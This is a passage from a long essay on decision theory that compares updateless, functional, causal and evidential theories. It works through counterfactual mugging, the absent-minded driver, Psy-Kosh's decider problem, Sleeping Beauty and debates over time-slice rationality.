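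Meacham considers an extreme version of transparent Newcomb in which the agent's initial probabilities already include what is in the boxes. Even if she can bind herself from the beginning, an agent who follows EDT takes both boxes and ends up poor. Meacham doesn't think this counts against EDT as ordinary transparent Newcomb does, because the agent never expected people who take one box to do better.

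### The procedures at three different times

The table compares these procedures in counterfactual mugging. In each case, the agent's first chance to plan, bind or rewrite herself is at 7 a.m., the coin lands tails at 9 a.m., and Omega predicts perfectly. Both Sons rewrite themselves at 7 a.m. whether or not they have heard of the game.

| Procedure | Hears of the game at 7; Omega studies her at 8 | Hears of it only after the toss; Omega studies her at 8 | Hears of it at 7; Omega studied her at 6 |
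|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | plans to pay, then refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Sophisticated | pays if she could buy a contract | refuses | with EDT, pays if she could buy a contract; with CDT, refuses |
| Resolute | pays | refuses | with EDT, pays; with CDT, refuses |
| Cohesive | pays | pays | pays |
| Son of CDT | pays | pays | refuses |
| Son of EDT | pays | pays | pays |
| UDT | pays | pays | pays |

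If the agent hears of the game only after the toss, it is too late to buy a contract or adopt a plan for it. A general commitment made at 7 still covers the game, because it doesn't have to mention Omega. Hearing about the game in time doesn't help a follower of CDT if Omega has already studied her, since she no longer sees any advantage in paying.

An agent who follows the causal version of cohesive decision theory pays in the last column because her initial standpoint is earlier than 6 a.m. If Omega had made its prediction before she was born, she would refuse, while an agent who follows the evidential version or UDT would still pay.

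### One commitment to cover everything

People can't rewrite their code, but they could resolve today to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Under the proposal to move updatelessness into a separate commitment theory, this resolution is called "the great commitment". Under that proposal, everyone should make it as soon as possible, more or less by definition. One attraction is that followers of CDT can accept it without believing they can influence the past.

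However, the argument from definition doesn't fully justify UDT. An agent should obviously commit now to whatever is best to commit to now, but doing so only makes her Son of CDT or Son of EDT. To behave like UDT, she must also follow policies that looked good only from some earlier standpoint, such as paying when she already knows the coin landed tails, and under her present theory she has no reason to commit to that. One reply is that the gap hardly matters for people, because nobody studied them closely enough before they made the commitment. This seems reasonable for now, but copies of a program's original code may survive and be studied, as in retro blackmail.

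Yudkowsky objects to having two subjects at all, because if CDT is the theory of rational choice, we also need a complicated account of the irrational procedure that a rational agent would force on her future self. He thinks it is simpler to have one principle that an agent would endorse both beforehand and when she chooses. But he grants that an absurd theory can also recommend itself. A rule of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet would do so, because "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before "Causal Decision Theory".

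Wanting to replace a theory does not always show that something is wrong with it. Meacham imagines someone who knows that a coin has landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it. She would like her later self to follow a rule of always betting on heads, but only because she expects to lose information. He therefore tests theories with agents who conditionalize, keep the same utilities and expect to follow the theory. CDT and EDT sometimes recommend other rules even to these agents.

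In a blog post, DiGiovanni questions whether a resolution commits anyone to anything. He agrees that an agent who can really bind her later self should do so, and thinks she then doesn't need UDT. But he argues that intending to do something isn't binding, just as declaring your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. He bases this on time-slice rationality, the view that what an agent should do at a given moment depends only on her state at that moment.

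DiGiovanni thinks ordinary resolutions often succeed because the later self has her own reasons to keep them. Someone who has already made the effort to get to the gym may find it easier to work out than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret would feel guilty about telling it. But he finds it hard to imagine looking at two full boxes and feeling worse about taking both. He worries that some people give up money to honor fake commitments, which never secured them any benefit because they could still have decided otherwise.

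But a commitment can be useful even if the later self is free to break it. Schwarz describes binding in the strict sense as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. According to Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, someone who acts on an ordinary past decision is still in rational control of what she does, and the decision guides her through its authority, not by physical force. People do carry out such resolutions, and Omega only has to forecast whether the agent will carry out hers, not whether she could have done otherwise.

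An unreliable resolution can therefore be worth something. Suppose the agent's resolve holds with probability r, and Omega can't predict her any better than that, so it rewards her on heads with probability r. The game is then worth

0.5 × r × $10,000 − 0.5 × r × $100 = $4,950r.

If her resolve holds half the time, the game is worth $2,475 to her, and she should pay up to another $2,475 for a contract that makes payment certain. DiGiovanni's examples give reason to think r may be much lower in front of Omega than at the gym. If r is below about 0.2, the game is worth less than a $1,000 entry fee. Someone who overestimates her resolve will pay the fee anyway, as the naive agent does.

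## Agents that cannot tell which moment or copy they are

When Omega asks for the $100, the agent knows how the coin landed. In other problems, an agent may know a great deal about how events unfold but not her own position in them. Beliefs about when or where one is, or which copy one is, are called self-locating beliefs, as opposed to beliefs about what the world is like. They can lead an agent to abandon her own plan even if she was certain beforehand that she would end up in exactly this position.

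### A driver who forgets the last exit

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who sits in a bar planning her trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to her. The second leads home, worth 4. If she drives past both, she spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second she won't remember having passed the first, so she has to follow the same plan at both.

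If she can't randomize, her best plan is to keep driving, since a plan to exit would take her off at the first exit. But when she follows this plan and comes to an exit, she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving the highway now seems worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice as much as the motel. She wants to change her plan, although her preferences haven't changed and she knew in the bar that she would reach an exit.

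The conflict remains if she can randomize. Let p be the probability that she continues at any exit she comes to. She gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the ex ante value is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Imagine that she makes 900 trips with this plan. She leaves at the first exit on 300 of them, gets home on 200 and ends up at the motel on 400. Along the way she sees the first exit 900 times and the second 600 times. So when she comes to an exit, it seems reasonable for her to give a probability of 3/5 to its being the first. The value of continuing with probability p is then

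0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p),

where the second term covers the case in which she has already passed the first exit. If she treats the 3/5 as fixed, the best value of p is 1/3. It seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to her plan. Yet a driver who always continued with probability 1/3 would average only 1 per trip.

One problem is that the 3/5 depends on the plan she is about to abandon. If she continues with probability 1/3, three quarters of the exits she sees are first exits. Repeating the calculation with that figure gives p = 1/2, and further repetitions converge to 4/9. That is the only plan the method leaves unchanged, and its average payoff is about 1.19 per trip.

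She could instead let the probability that she is at the first exit change with her plan from the start. If she continues with probability p, that probability is 1/(1 + p). Putting this into the formula gives (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is greatest when p is about 0.53. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) did this calculation and explained why she shouldn't maximize this quantity. Every trip that earns anything reaches two exits, so the numerator counts each payoff twice. The denominator is the average number of exits she reaches per trip. She is therefore maximizing her average payoff per exit reached, which she can raise by reaching fewer exits. Over 900 trips she would earn about 1,148 this way, compared with 1,200 under her original plan.

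In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) nevertheless defend 0.53. They have the driver assign probabilities to combinations of a final destination and a time period, then rule out the combination in which she has already taken the first exit. They argue that the resulting plan is time consistent and is the only one that protects her against a series of bets that guarantees a loss. The commenter accepted that the formula is a good guide to bets on her payoff offered separately at every exit. But a driver who cares only about where she spends the night does better with 2/3.

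### Changing one choice at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that this produces a paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit can determine only what she does there, so she should hold her behavior at the other exit fixed when she considers a change.

Suppose she expects to continue with probability q at the other exit. If she is at the first exit, continuing is worth q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q, and exiting is worth nothing. If she is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. The probabilities of these two positions are 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q), so the advantage of continuing over exiting is

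[(4 − 3q) − 3q]/(1 + q) = (4 − 6q)/(1 + q).

This is zero when q = 2/3. Continuing and exiting are then both worth 1.6, so she has no reason to depart from her plan. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* gives the same algebra. Her later judgment agrees with her plan because 4 − 6q is also the slope of the ex ante value, and that slope is zero at the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan always passes this test, which they call modified multiself consistency. Aumann and his colleagues also describe the agreement as general in *The Forgetful Passenger*.

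Plans other than the best one can also pass the test. Suppose the first exit were worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 4. Driving past both exits would be best. But a driver who plans always to exit knows that any exit she reaches is the first. If she drove past it just this once, she would leave at the second and get nothing, so she exits. The two copies with different numbers had a similar problem, since neither could improve the outcome by reasoning about her own choice alone.

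There may also be no plan that passes. In the original problem, a driver who can't randomize wants to exit if she expects to continue at the other exit, and wants to continue if she expects to exit there. Dai lists these drawbacks and suggests that the driver remember or recalculate the best plan at each exit and carry it out, which is essentially what UDT does. His program for the problem runs the driver's algorithm twice, each time with a new random string as input, and the algorithm returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings. It never calculates the probability of being at the first exit. Dai admits that this is unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

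Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied to their critics that they saw no compelling reason for the driver to treat a change of mind as a single event. If she decides to exit here, they argued, she should not simply assume that she will act differently at another exit, where she will be in the same state of mind. This is in effect the dispute between CDT and EDT. CDT holds her choice at the other exit fixed, while EDT treats her present choice as evidence of what she does at both. Her poor memory links the two choices, so no predictor is needed.

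### One decider or nine

A problem devised by a LessWrong commenter called Psy-Kosh shows that the same kind of conflict can arise among ordinary people with good memories. Psy-Kosh adapted a puzzle about copies that Yudkowsky had posed in 2009, replacing the copies with different people. The problem casts doubt on the idea that the driver goes wrong because probabilities make no sense for an agent who can't tell one moment from another.

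Ten people care only about how much money goes to a certain charity. An organizer will toss a fair coin and randomly pick one of the ten to be a decider if it lands heads, or nine of them if it lands tails. The deciders, who can't communicate, each say "yea" or "nay". If they all say "yea", the charity gets $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

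The ten can agree on a plan beforehand. A plan to say "yea" is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550 and a plan to say "nay" is worth $700, so they settle on "nay".

Ann then learns that she is a decider. This was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so her probability of tails rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If all the deciders say "yea", she now expects a donation of 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910. If they all say "nay", she still expects $700. She expects the other deciders to reason as she does, so "yea" looks better. But deciders would reach this conclusion however the coin landed, so the donation would average only $550.

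Ann's probability of 0.9 is correct. She knows who she is and has conditionalized on ordinary evidence, and she should use that probability for a private bet on the coin. She should also say "yea" if only her answer counted and the charity got nothing whenever she wasn't a decider. In that case, before she learns whether she is a decider, a plan to say "yea" would be worth 0.45 × $1,000 + 0.05 × $100 = $455, and a plan to say "nay" would be worth 0.5 × $700 = $350. Dividing both by 0.5, her probability of becoming a decider, gives the $910 and $700 that she calculates afterward.

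In the actual problem, however, nine people make this calculation on tails, and each counts the whole donation. Adding up the $455 for all ten people gives $4,550, although the expected donation is only $550.

One remedy is for each decider to take credit for only her share of the donation. On tails, Ann is responsible for a ninth of it, so the two answers are worth:

- "yea": 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000/9 = $110
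- "nay": 0.1 × $700 + 0.9 × $700/9 = $140

These values are in the same ratio as $550 and $700, so she keeps to the plan. She has still updated on being a decider, but dividing by nine cancels the update's effect on her choice. The arithmetic works, but this is an odd way to value a donation, since $1,000 does the charity just as much good whether one person or nine secured it.

Ann cannot solve the problem by holding the others' answers fixed. If she does, she should say whatever she expects them to say, because on tails a single different answer would lose the whole donation. That reasoning supports everyone saying "yea" as well as everyone saying "nay". Only comparing the two group policies shows which is better. An updateless decider makes that comparison and says "nay", without having to decide how much of the credit is hers.

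### Beliefs and decisions in Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers also disagree about what probabilities an agent should assign when it may have copies or lose its memory. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

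Halfers say 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake whatever happened. They divide the probability of tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. Thirders say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings follow heads. The driver who counted 900 first exits and 600 second exits was reasoning as a thirder. A halfer in her place would divide the probability of each trip equally among the exits it reaches, and would assign a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit.

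Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes to work out what Beauty should do without settling this dispute. Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and that she cares about the total amount she gains. On Sunday, she can calculate that buying at a price of £x gains her 2(1 − x) on tails and loses x on heads, so the policy of buying has an ex ante value of

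0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x.

She should want to buy at any price below £2/3. What she will actually pay when she wakes depends on both her beliefs and her decision theory. On tails, a follower of EDT counts the gain from both coupons, because her decision today is evidence of what she does on the other day. A follower of CDT counts only the coupon in front of her. The highest prices they will pay are:

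| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| EDT | £0.67 | £0.80 |

Two of the four combinations match the plan. A thirder who follows CDT counts the second awakening when she forms her beliefs, and a halfer who follows EDT counts it when she values the purchase. A thirder who follows EDT counts it at both steps, as Ann did, and pays too much. Beauty's purchases therefore don't reveal whether she is a halfer or a thirder. Armstrong takes this as a sign that probability is the wrong tool for such cases.

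Armstrong's replacement, anthropic decision theory (ADT), uses only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, such as 1/2 for each side of the coin. For problems with several agents, he defines a linking as a restriction on their possible joint decisions. A linking is self-confirming if the agents' belief in it leads them to make it true. For example, two identical agents who believe they will decide alike will do so. If they instead believe they will decide differently, they still decide alike, because they reason identically from that belief, so this second linking is not self-confirming. An agent who follows ADT adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximizes expected utility given that linking. Armstrong describes ADT as a version of UDT and FDT for problems of self-location.

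Agents can link their decisions even if they aren't identical. Suppose each awakened Beauty has an independent 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value. They can still do so if the price is below £0.67 or above £0.72. Between those prices, believing that they will decide alike could lead one to buy and the other to refuse, which would make the belief false. Armstrong says that ADT also needs a fair way to divide gains between agents whose interests differ, but he leaves this open.

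### Should beliefs fit the decision theory?

A pair of bets might lead someone who finds both EDT and thirding convincing to give one of them up. On Sunday, Beauty can accept a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Its expected value is $1.50, so she accepts. At each awakening, she can accept a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. If the coin landed tails, she wakes twice and wins $12 in total. A thirder who follows EDT therefore values accepting at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, and accepts again. Together, the bets lose her $2 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

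DiGiovanni defends this combination in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). His defense covers several rules, including thirding, that let an agent learn about the world from the fact that she exists and observes what she does. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, he says, EDT tells her to make sure she doesn't take both bets. If she can't, then when she wakes she thinks tails is likely enough to make the second bet worthwhile. The combined loss on the two bets matters to someone choosing between plans on Sunday, but she is no longer making that choice. How far a later self may disregard the earlier perspective in this way is a general question about time-slice rationality.

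DiGiovanni also argues that Beauty's beliefs shouldn't depend on her decision theory. If she should be a halfer because she follows EDT, then she should become a thirder if she converts to CDT, and hold a position in between if she is undecided. Her beliefs would also have to vary with how much she cares about the people she might be. He knows of no other subject in which a person's view of the facts should depend on her view of how to act. He adds that halfing doesn't always protect a follower of EDT. In a case Vincent Conitzer published in 2017, agents in slightly different situations make matching decisions, and a halfer who follows EDT again accepts bets that guarantee a loss.

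A critic on LessWrong compared the combination to following two recipes for purple paint at once. Either recipe works alone, but one adds the red first and the other adds it last, so someone who follows both adds too much red. DiGiovanni replied that the two theories serve different purposes, since one is about what to believe and the other about what to do, and that neither is meant to reproduce the best ex ante plan.

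This seems right about belief. Psy-Kosh's problem supports it, since Ann should be 90% confident of tails whatever her decision theory. But it doesn't follow that she should multiply that probability by the whole donation. An updateless agent can agree with DiGiovanni about what to believe and still choose her policy by its ex ante value.

### The agent as the predictor's simulation

If self-locating beliefs can lead an agent away from the best policy, the right ones might also lead her back to it. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the agent's choice by simulating her. The simulation can't tell that it is a simulation, so the agent can't be sure whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. A follower of CDT who gives each possibility a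 probability of 1/2 therefore values taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both. She should take one box as long as her probability of being simulated is above 1/1001.

The argument extends to counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega finds out whether the agent would have paid by simulating her and telling the simulation that it landed tails. Someone who hears "tails" is then either the real agent after tails or the simulation after heads. If she thinks these equally likely, paying is worth

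0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

which is exactly its ex ante value. She has updated on everything she observed, but hearing "tails" no longer rules out heads.

Halfers and thirders disagree again when the predictor is less accurate. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, describes a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it simulates the agent. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. Both take one box. The thirder values this at about $332,667 more than taking both, while the ex ante difference is $499,000. The ex ante figure is one and a half times as large because an average of one and a half agents make the choice.

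Cooper and her colleagues ask how widely this strategy works. For each part of the environment that depends on the agent, such as a predictor or a twin, they define a function from the agent's policy to that part's behavior. They then look for self-locating beliefs under which CDT would endorse the best ex ante policy, meaning the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent having it.

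They prove that this is possible with ordinary simulations if each function can be reproduced by drawing a fixed number of independent samples of the agent's behavior and responding to them. This means the function must be a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients. A CDT agent with thirder beliefs about the simulations can then accept any policy whose ex ante value would not be raised by a small shift toward another action. These policies always include the best ones but can also include worse ones.

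In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is how Theodora would behave if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. With six simulations and one real Dorothea, a thirder assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. CDT then endorses three policies: defecting for certain (ex ante value about 2.08), cooperating with probability 0.36 (about 1.68), and cooperating with probability 0.88 (about 2.19). The last is the best policy available to her, but the second is the worst.

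If a function is continuous but not a polynomial of the right kind, a series of simulations can approximate it, and CDT endorses policies along the way that approach the best ones. If the function is differentiable, Cooper and her colleagues can assign suitable self-locating beliefs directly, without modeling any simulations. But if it has jumps, in some cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief will always make CDT accept the best policy. The function jumps, for example, when a predictor fills the box only if the agent takes one box with a probability of at least 0.9. The proofs also require choices at different times to be independent given the policies, and the version of CDT they use works poorly if the agent can't randomize.

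It is also doubtful whether the agent should have these beliefs. If Omega runs detailed simulations, she has good reason to wonder whether she is one. But a predictor might rely on a questionnaire or on the past behavior of people like her, and then nothing in the prediction seems to have her experiences. Cooper and her colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway if it is certain to match what she does. DiGiovanni's complaint applies here, because the agent seems to be choosing a belief because of the action it supports.

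### Copies that care only about themselves

The simulation argument also requires the simulated agent to care about the real one's money. The argument fails if each cares only about what she herself receives and the simulation ends as soon as it has chosen. Taking one box then brings the agent nothing if she is the simulation and costs her $1,000 if she is real. At even odds, it is worth $500 less to her than taking both.

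Armstrong finds that the price Beauty should pay for a coupon also depends on whom she cares about. If she cares about the total welfare of everyone who wakes, she should pay up to £2/3. If she cares about their average welfare, a purchase on tails counts as a single gain of 1 − x, and she should pay only up to £1/2. If she also includes other people in the average, the limit rises toward £2/3 as their number grows, and is about £0.65 with ten others.

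Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong considers a version in which the experimenters create both Sleeping Beauty and Snow White on tails, but only one of them on heads, with equal probability. A selfish Beauty doesn't care about Snow White's coupon on tails. How much she should pay for her own depends on whether she cares about a heads world in which Snow White exists instead of her. If she identifies with anyone who has her psychology, she counts Snow White's loss there as her own and should pay up to £1/2. If she identifies only with her own body, she ignores that loss and should pay up to £2/3.

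In this way, Dai has written, UDT turns problems about self-location into ethical problems. He illustrates this with a case like Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies that the universe contains vastly more observers than the other. A philosopher who reasons as a thirder tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the more populous universe is almost certainly the real one. A philosopher who follows UDT doesn't assign that probability, and instead considers how a policy of skipping the experiment would affect people in each possible universe. Skipping it would save a small sum for each of an enormous number of people in one universe, at the risk of a disaster for far fewer people in the other. How to weigh the savings against the risk depends on the agent's values.

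Another contributor to the forum objected that this hides the problem instead of solving it. The contributor argued that someone who goes through many experiments that split observers will see some outcomes more often than others, and that surely there is a fact about which frequencies she should expect, whatever her values.

Selfish values also raise a difficulty for UDT itself. Suppose an agent is about to be copied and cares equally about both resulting people. After the copying, the original can give up one chocolate so that the copy gets three. The agent wants this trade before she is copied, but afterward the original knows which one she is, cares only about herself, and would rather keep the chocolate.

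This resembles counterfactual mugging, but the conflict isn't purely about information. Even given a full description of what will happen to both people, the earlier self prefers the history in which the copy gets three chocolates, and the later self prefers the one in which the original keeps hers. By that test her values have changed, as those of Strotz's consumer did. In another sense they haven't, because her standard may have been "what is good for me" all along, with "me" now referring to only one of the two. Dai's formula for UDT assigns utilities to complete histories, so it can't represent a value that depends on who is evaluating them. The agent has to specify in advance whose welfare counts.

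In a reply to DiGiovanni, Dai argued that many agents would choose to do this. If an agent expects her later selves to update, or to favor themselves, in ways she now dislikes, she has reason to make herself updateless and give up her selfish values. Most agents who ever exist may then descend from ones that made this change, and Dai thought it would be strange if the correct way of forming beliefs were one that almost nobody used. DiGiovanni didn't find this strange, since their predecessors would have bound those agents not to update, and nobody had bound him. He also saw no reason why the rarity of selfish values should affect his own.

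Dai has considered several options for people with selfish values. They could freeze their current values, so that later copies would still serve the person who made the decision. They could go back to the values of some earlier self. Or, because they care about not becoming too alien, they could keep a decision theory that looks irrational. He said he didn't know which to recommend.

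## Whether the later self has reason to follow the earlier policy

An agent who has bound herself to pay Omega has nothing left to decide. Suppose instead that she signed no contract and made no resolution. The coin has landed tails, she can keep her $100, and she knows that her earlier self would have wanted her to hand it over. Under UDT, she should pay. Critics ask why the wishes of an earlier self, who didn't know how the coin would land, should give her any reason to pay now.

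### Two deciders with different evidence

On time-slice rationality, which the philosopher Brian Hedden defended in 2015, the earlier self's plans count for very little. DiGiovanni applies Hedden's view to UDT by treating the agent before the coin toss and the agent after it as two decision-makers. They share most or all of their values but have different evidence, and there is no privileged standpoint that both must accept. The later self needs to consider the earlier one only as she would any other agent she might have to coordinate with.

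*You're Not One "You"*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a similar point with a lower-stakes version of the mugging. You win $2 if a coin lands heads and a nearly infallible predictor has forecast that you would pay $1 on tails. Paying has an ex ante value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and refusing is worth nothing. The essay then divides the parts among three people. Alice decides whether to accept the toss. If the coin lands heads, Bob receives $2, provided the predictor forecast that Clare would pay $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves. Alice and Bob both want Clare to pay. When the coin lands tails, Clare keeps her dollar, and few people would call her irrational. In the original game, the earlier self is in Alice's position, and the selves who see heads and tails are in Bob's and Clare's. These selves are more alike and more closely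 connected than three strangers, but the essay denies that this obliges them to want the same thing.

Clare would refuse to pay even if she cared about Bob as much as Alice does. Once the coin has landed tails, Bob gets nothing whatever she does, so her dollar would help nobody. She would pay only if she cared about what Bob could have expected before the toss, which is an odd thing to care about afterward. The difference in evidence is therefore enough to produce the conflict, as DiGiovanni's version assumes. Clare's selfishness adds a difference in values, because the earlier self cared about both possible successors. The conflict then resembles that of Strotz's consumer, and her refusal becomes easier to accept than it should be.

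### A loss that neither self could have avoided

Critics of CDT and EDT often describe a series of choices that leaves an agent certainly worse off, by her own values, than another series would have. Buying a contract before Omega's game can have this result. Suppose the agent's friend charges $50 to hold a deposit that she will lose if she refuses to pay Omega. She then gains $9,950 on heads and loses $150 on tails. If she had paid Omega without buying the contract, she would have been $50 better off either way.

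DiGiovanni would say that neither self has made a mistake. The earlier self chose whether to buy the contract, and she chose well because the game would have been worth nothing to her without it. The later self chose between paying Omega and losing a larger deposit, and she also chose well. Neither could choose "no contract, then pay" alone, because that takes one decision from each. An earlier self can sometimes reduce the loss, for example by turning down an attractive first bet because she expects her later self to accept a second one that combines badly with it. But the later self doesn't choose the whole sequence, so she has no duty to make it turn out well.

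If the hitchhiker in the desert would willingly rig up a bomb to blow off her arm unless she paid the driver, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks, why shouldn't she skip the bomb and just pay? DiGiovanni answers with a comparison. Suppose your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless and demands that she burn $5. Nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn it.

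The comparison is persuasive because burning the money no longer helps anyone. But it leaves out the prediction. If the driver had rescued you only because of a prediction that your mother would burn the $5, you and she would both have wanted her to be someone who would burn it. The original question would remain of whether this gives her a reason to burn it once you are safe.

One might also worry that an agent who isn't bound by her past intentions could never finish anything, since some time always passes between deciding and acting. DiGiovanni thinks this gap is usually harmless, because either the agent learns nothing relevant in between and would decide the same way again, or forming the intention starts the behavior and leaves nothing more to decide. An agent looking at two full glass boxes, however, has learned something important and still has a choice. His answer works better for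 getting out of a chair than for writing a book, because an author learns a great deal along the way and usually doesn't reconsider the whole project each time. But an author who did reconsider might well find that she still had good reasons to go on, whereas the agent who has lost the toss has no such reasons.

Treating the earlier and later selves as separate agents doesn't explain every loss. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two scenarios in which a follower of CDT voluntarily gives up money. In one, she makes a series of choices, and a defender of time-slice rationality can again attribute the loss to different selves. In the other, she loses money in expectation through a single choice, so that reply isn't available. Refusing to pay Omega after tails is also a single choice, but the later self expects it to save her $100.

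A defender of UDT may object that the later self is choosing a policy, and that paying is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni replies that paying makes the most money only according to the prior, which the later self no longer accepts. Insisting that she use the prior anyway assumes that updateless choice is correct. That seems fair, but he also makes an assumption, which is that she should use only her current probabilities.

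### How to measure success

Both sides agree on how much money people will make. Suppose 2,000 people face the transparent Newcomb problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and 1,000 of them always take one box while the other 1,000 always take both.

| Group | See the million | Each of these gets | See an empty box | Each of these gets | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 990 | $1,000,000 | 10 | $0 | $990,000 |
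| Always take both | 10 | $1,001,000 | 990 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Among people who see the million, those who take both boxes do better than those who take only one, and the same is true among people who see an empty box. But people who take both boxes do far worse on average, because most of them see an empty box.

Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms in the post *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He grants that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average. In a comment on the post, he proposes testing instead which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. This amounts to comparing agents who see the same thing, and CDT generally wins that comparison. He adds that he can't prove his test is better.

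*You’re Not One “You”* turns this into a charge of circularity. Defending updateless choice on the grounds that its followers get rich measures success from the earlier self's standpoint, when the dispute is about whether that standpoint should decide the matter. Objecting that paying Omega loses $100 is equally circular, because it measures success from the later self's standpoint. Caspar Oesterheld had already made the underlying point without dividing the agent into separate selves. He argued that decision theorists have no agreed measure of performance, even for a single problem, and that settling on one is probably as hard as settling on a decision theory. Each plausible measure tends to have a plausible theory that does well by it.

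Some conclude that there is no fact about this to discover. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* compares the dispute to an argument about which programming language is best, rather than one about the chemical structure of benzene. *You're Not One "You"* says that most people's intuitions probably favor the later self, but it is skeptical of intuitions in these cases. It suggests that decision theory, which tells an agent how to pursue given goals, may be unable to determine what several selves should all be pursuing.

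Yudkowsky and Soares offer a test that might seem neutral. They argue that a parent who holds any decision theory would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT, because people who follow it get more of what they want. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replies that this depends on the world she lives in and on what her parent knows. In a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, any other theory would be better for her. And if the predictors were long dead and her parent already knew what was in their closed boxes, her parent should hope that she followed CDT and took both boxes. So a parent's hopes have the same weakness as the other measures, because they change when the parent learns something.

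Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that UDT at least has a clear standard, which is expected value according to its own prior. MacAskill doubted that this standard was sensible. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. MacAskill argued that avocado is still the better choice according to the prior. Demski answered that the policy with the highest expected value under the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to like, so an updateless agent chooses hummus. This answers the sandwich objection, but the standard still isn't neutral between the earlier and later selves, because it ranks policies by the earlier self's prior.

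Even someone who accepts the ex ante standard has to decide whose behavior to vary when comparing policies. In Schwarz's example Procreation, an agent is deciding whether to have a child. She is sure that doing so would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, she would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having one. A follower of CDT with the same father also exists and can remain childless and happy. Schwarz sees no statistical sense in which the follower of FDT does better, since her father's choice had already secured her existence and her misery gains her nothing more. A commenter objected that the father must have reasoned the same way about his own father, and so on back, which makes it hard to see how the family began.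 But the example needs only two generations to raise the difficulty. When the agent compares her options under FDT, she supposes that the theory itself gives a different answer, and this supposition changes other people's choices as well as her own.

### A mugging on both sides of the coin

Two contributors to LessWrong independently devised a game in which paying wins by both measures. Omega again tosses a fair coin and tells the agent the result, but now it asks her for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. One of the inventors called this the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. With a perfect predictor, her four policies have these results:

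| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 |

An agent who always pays ends up $9,900 richer than one who always refuses, whether one evaluates them before or after the toss. Seeing which did better doesn't require giving the prior a special status. In a comment on *You're Not One "You"*, one of the inventors took the game to show a limit to thinking of oneself as completely separate from the agents in other branches.

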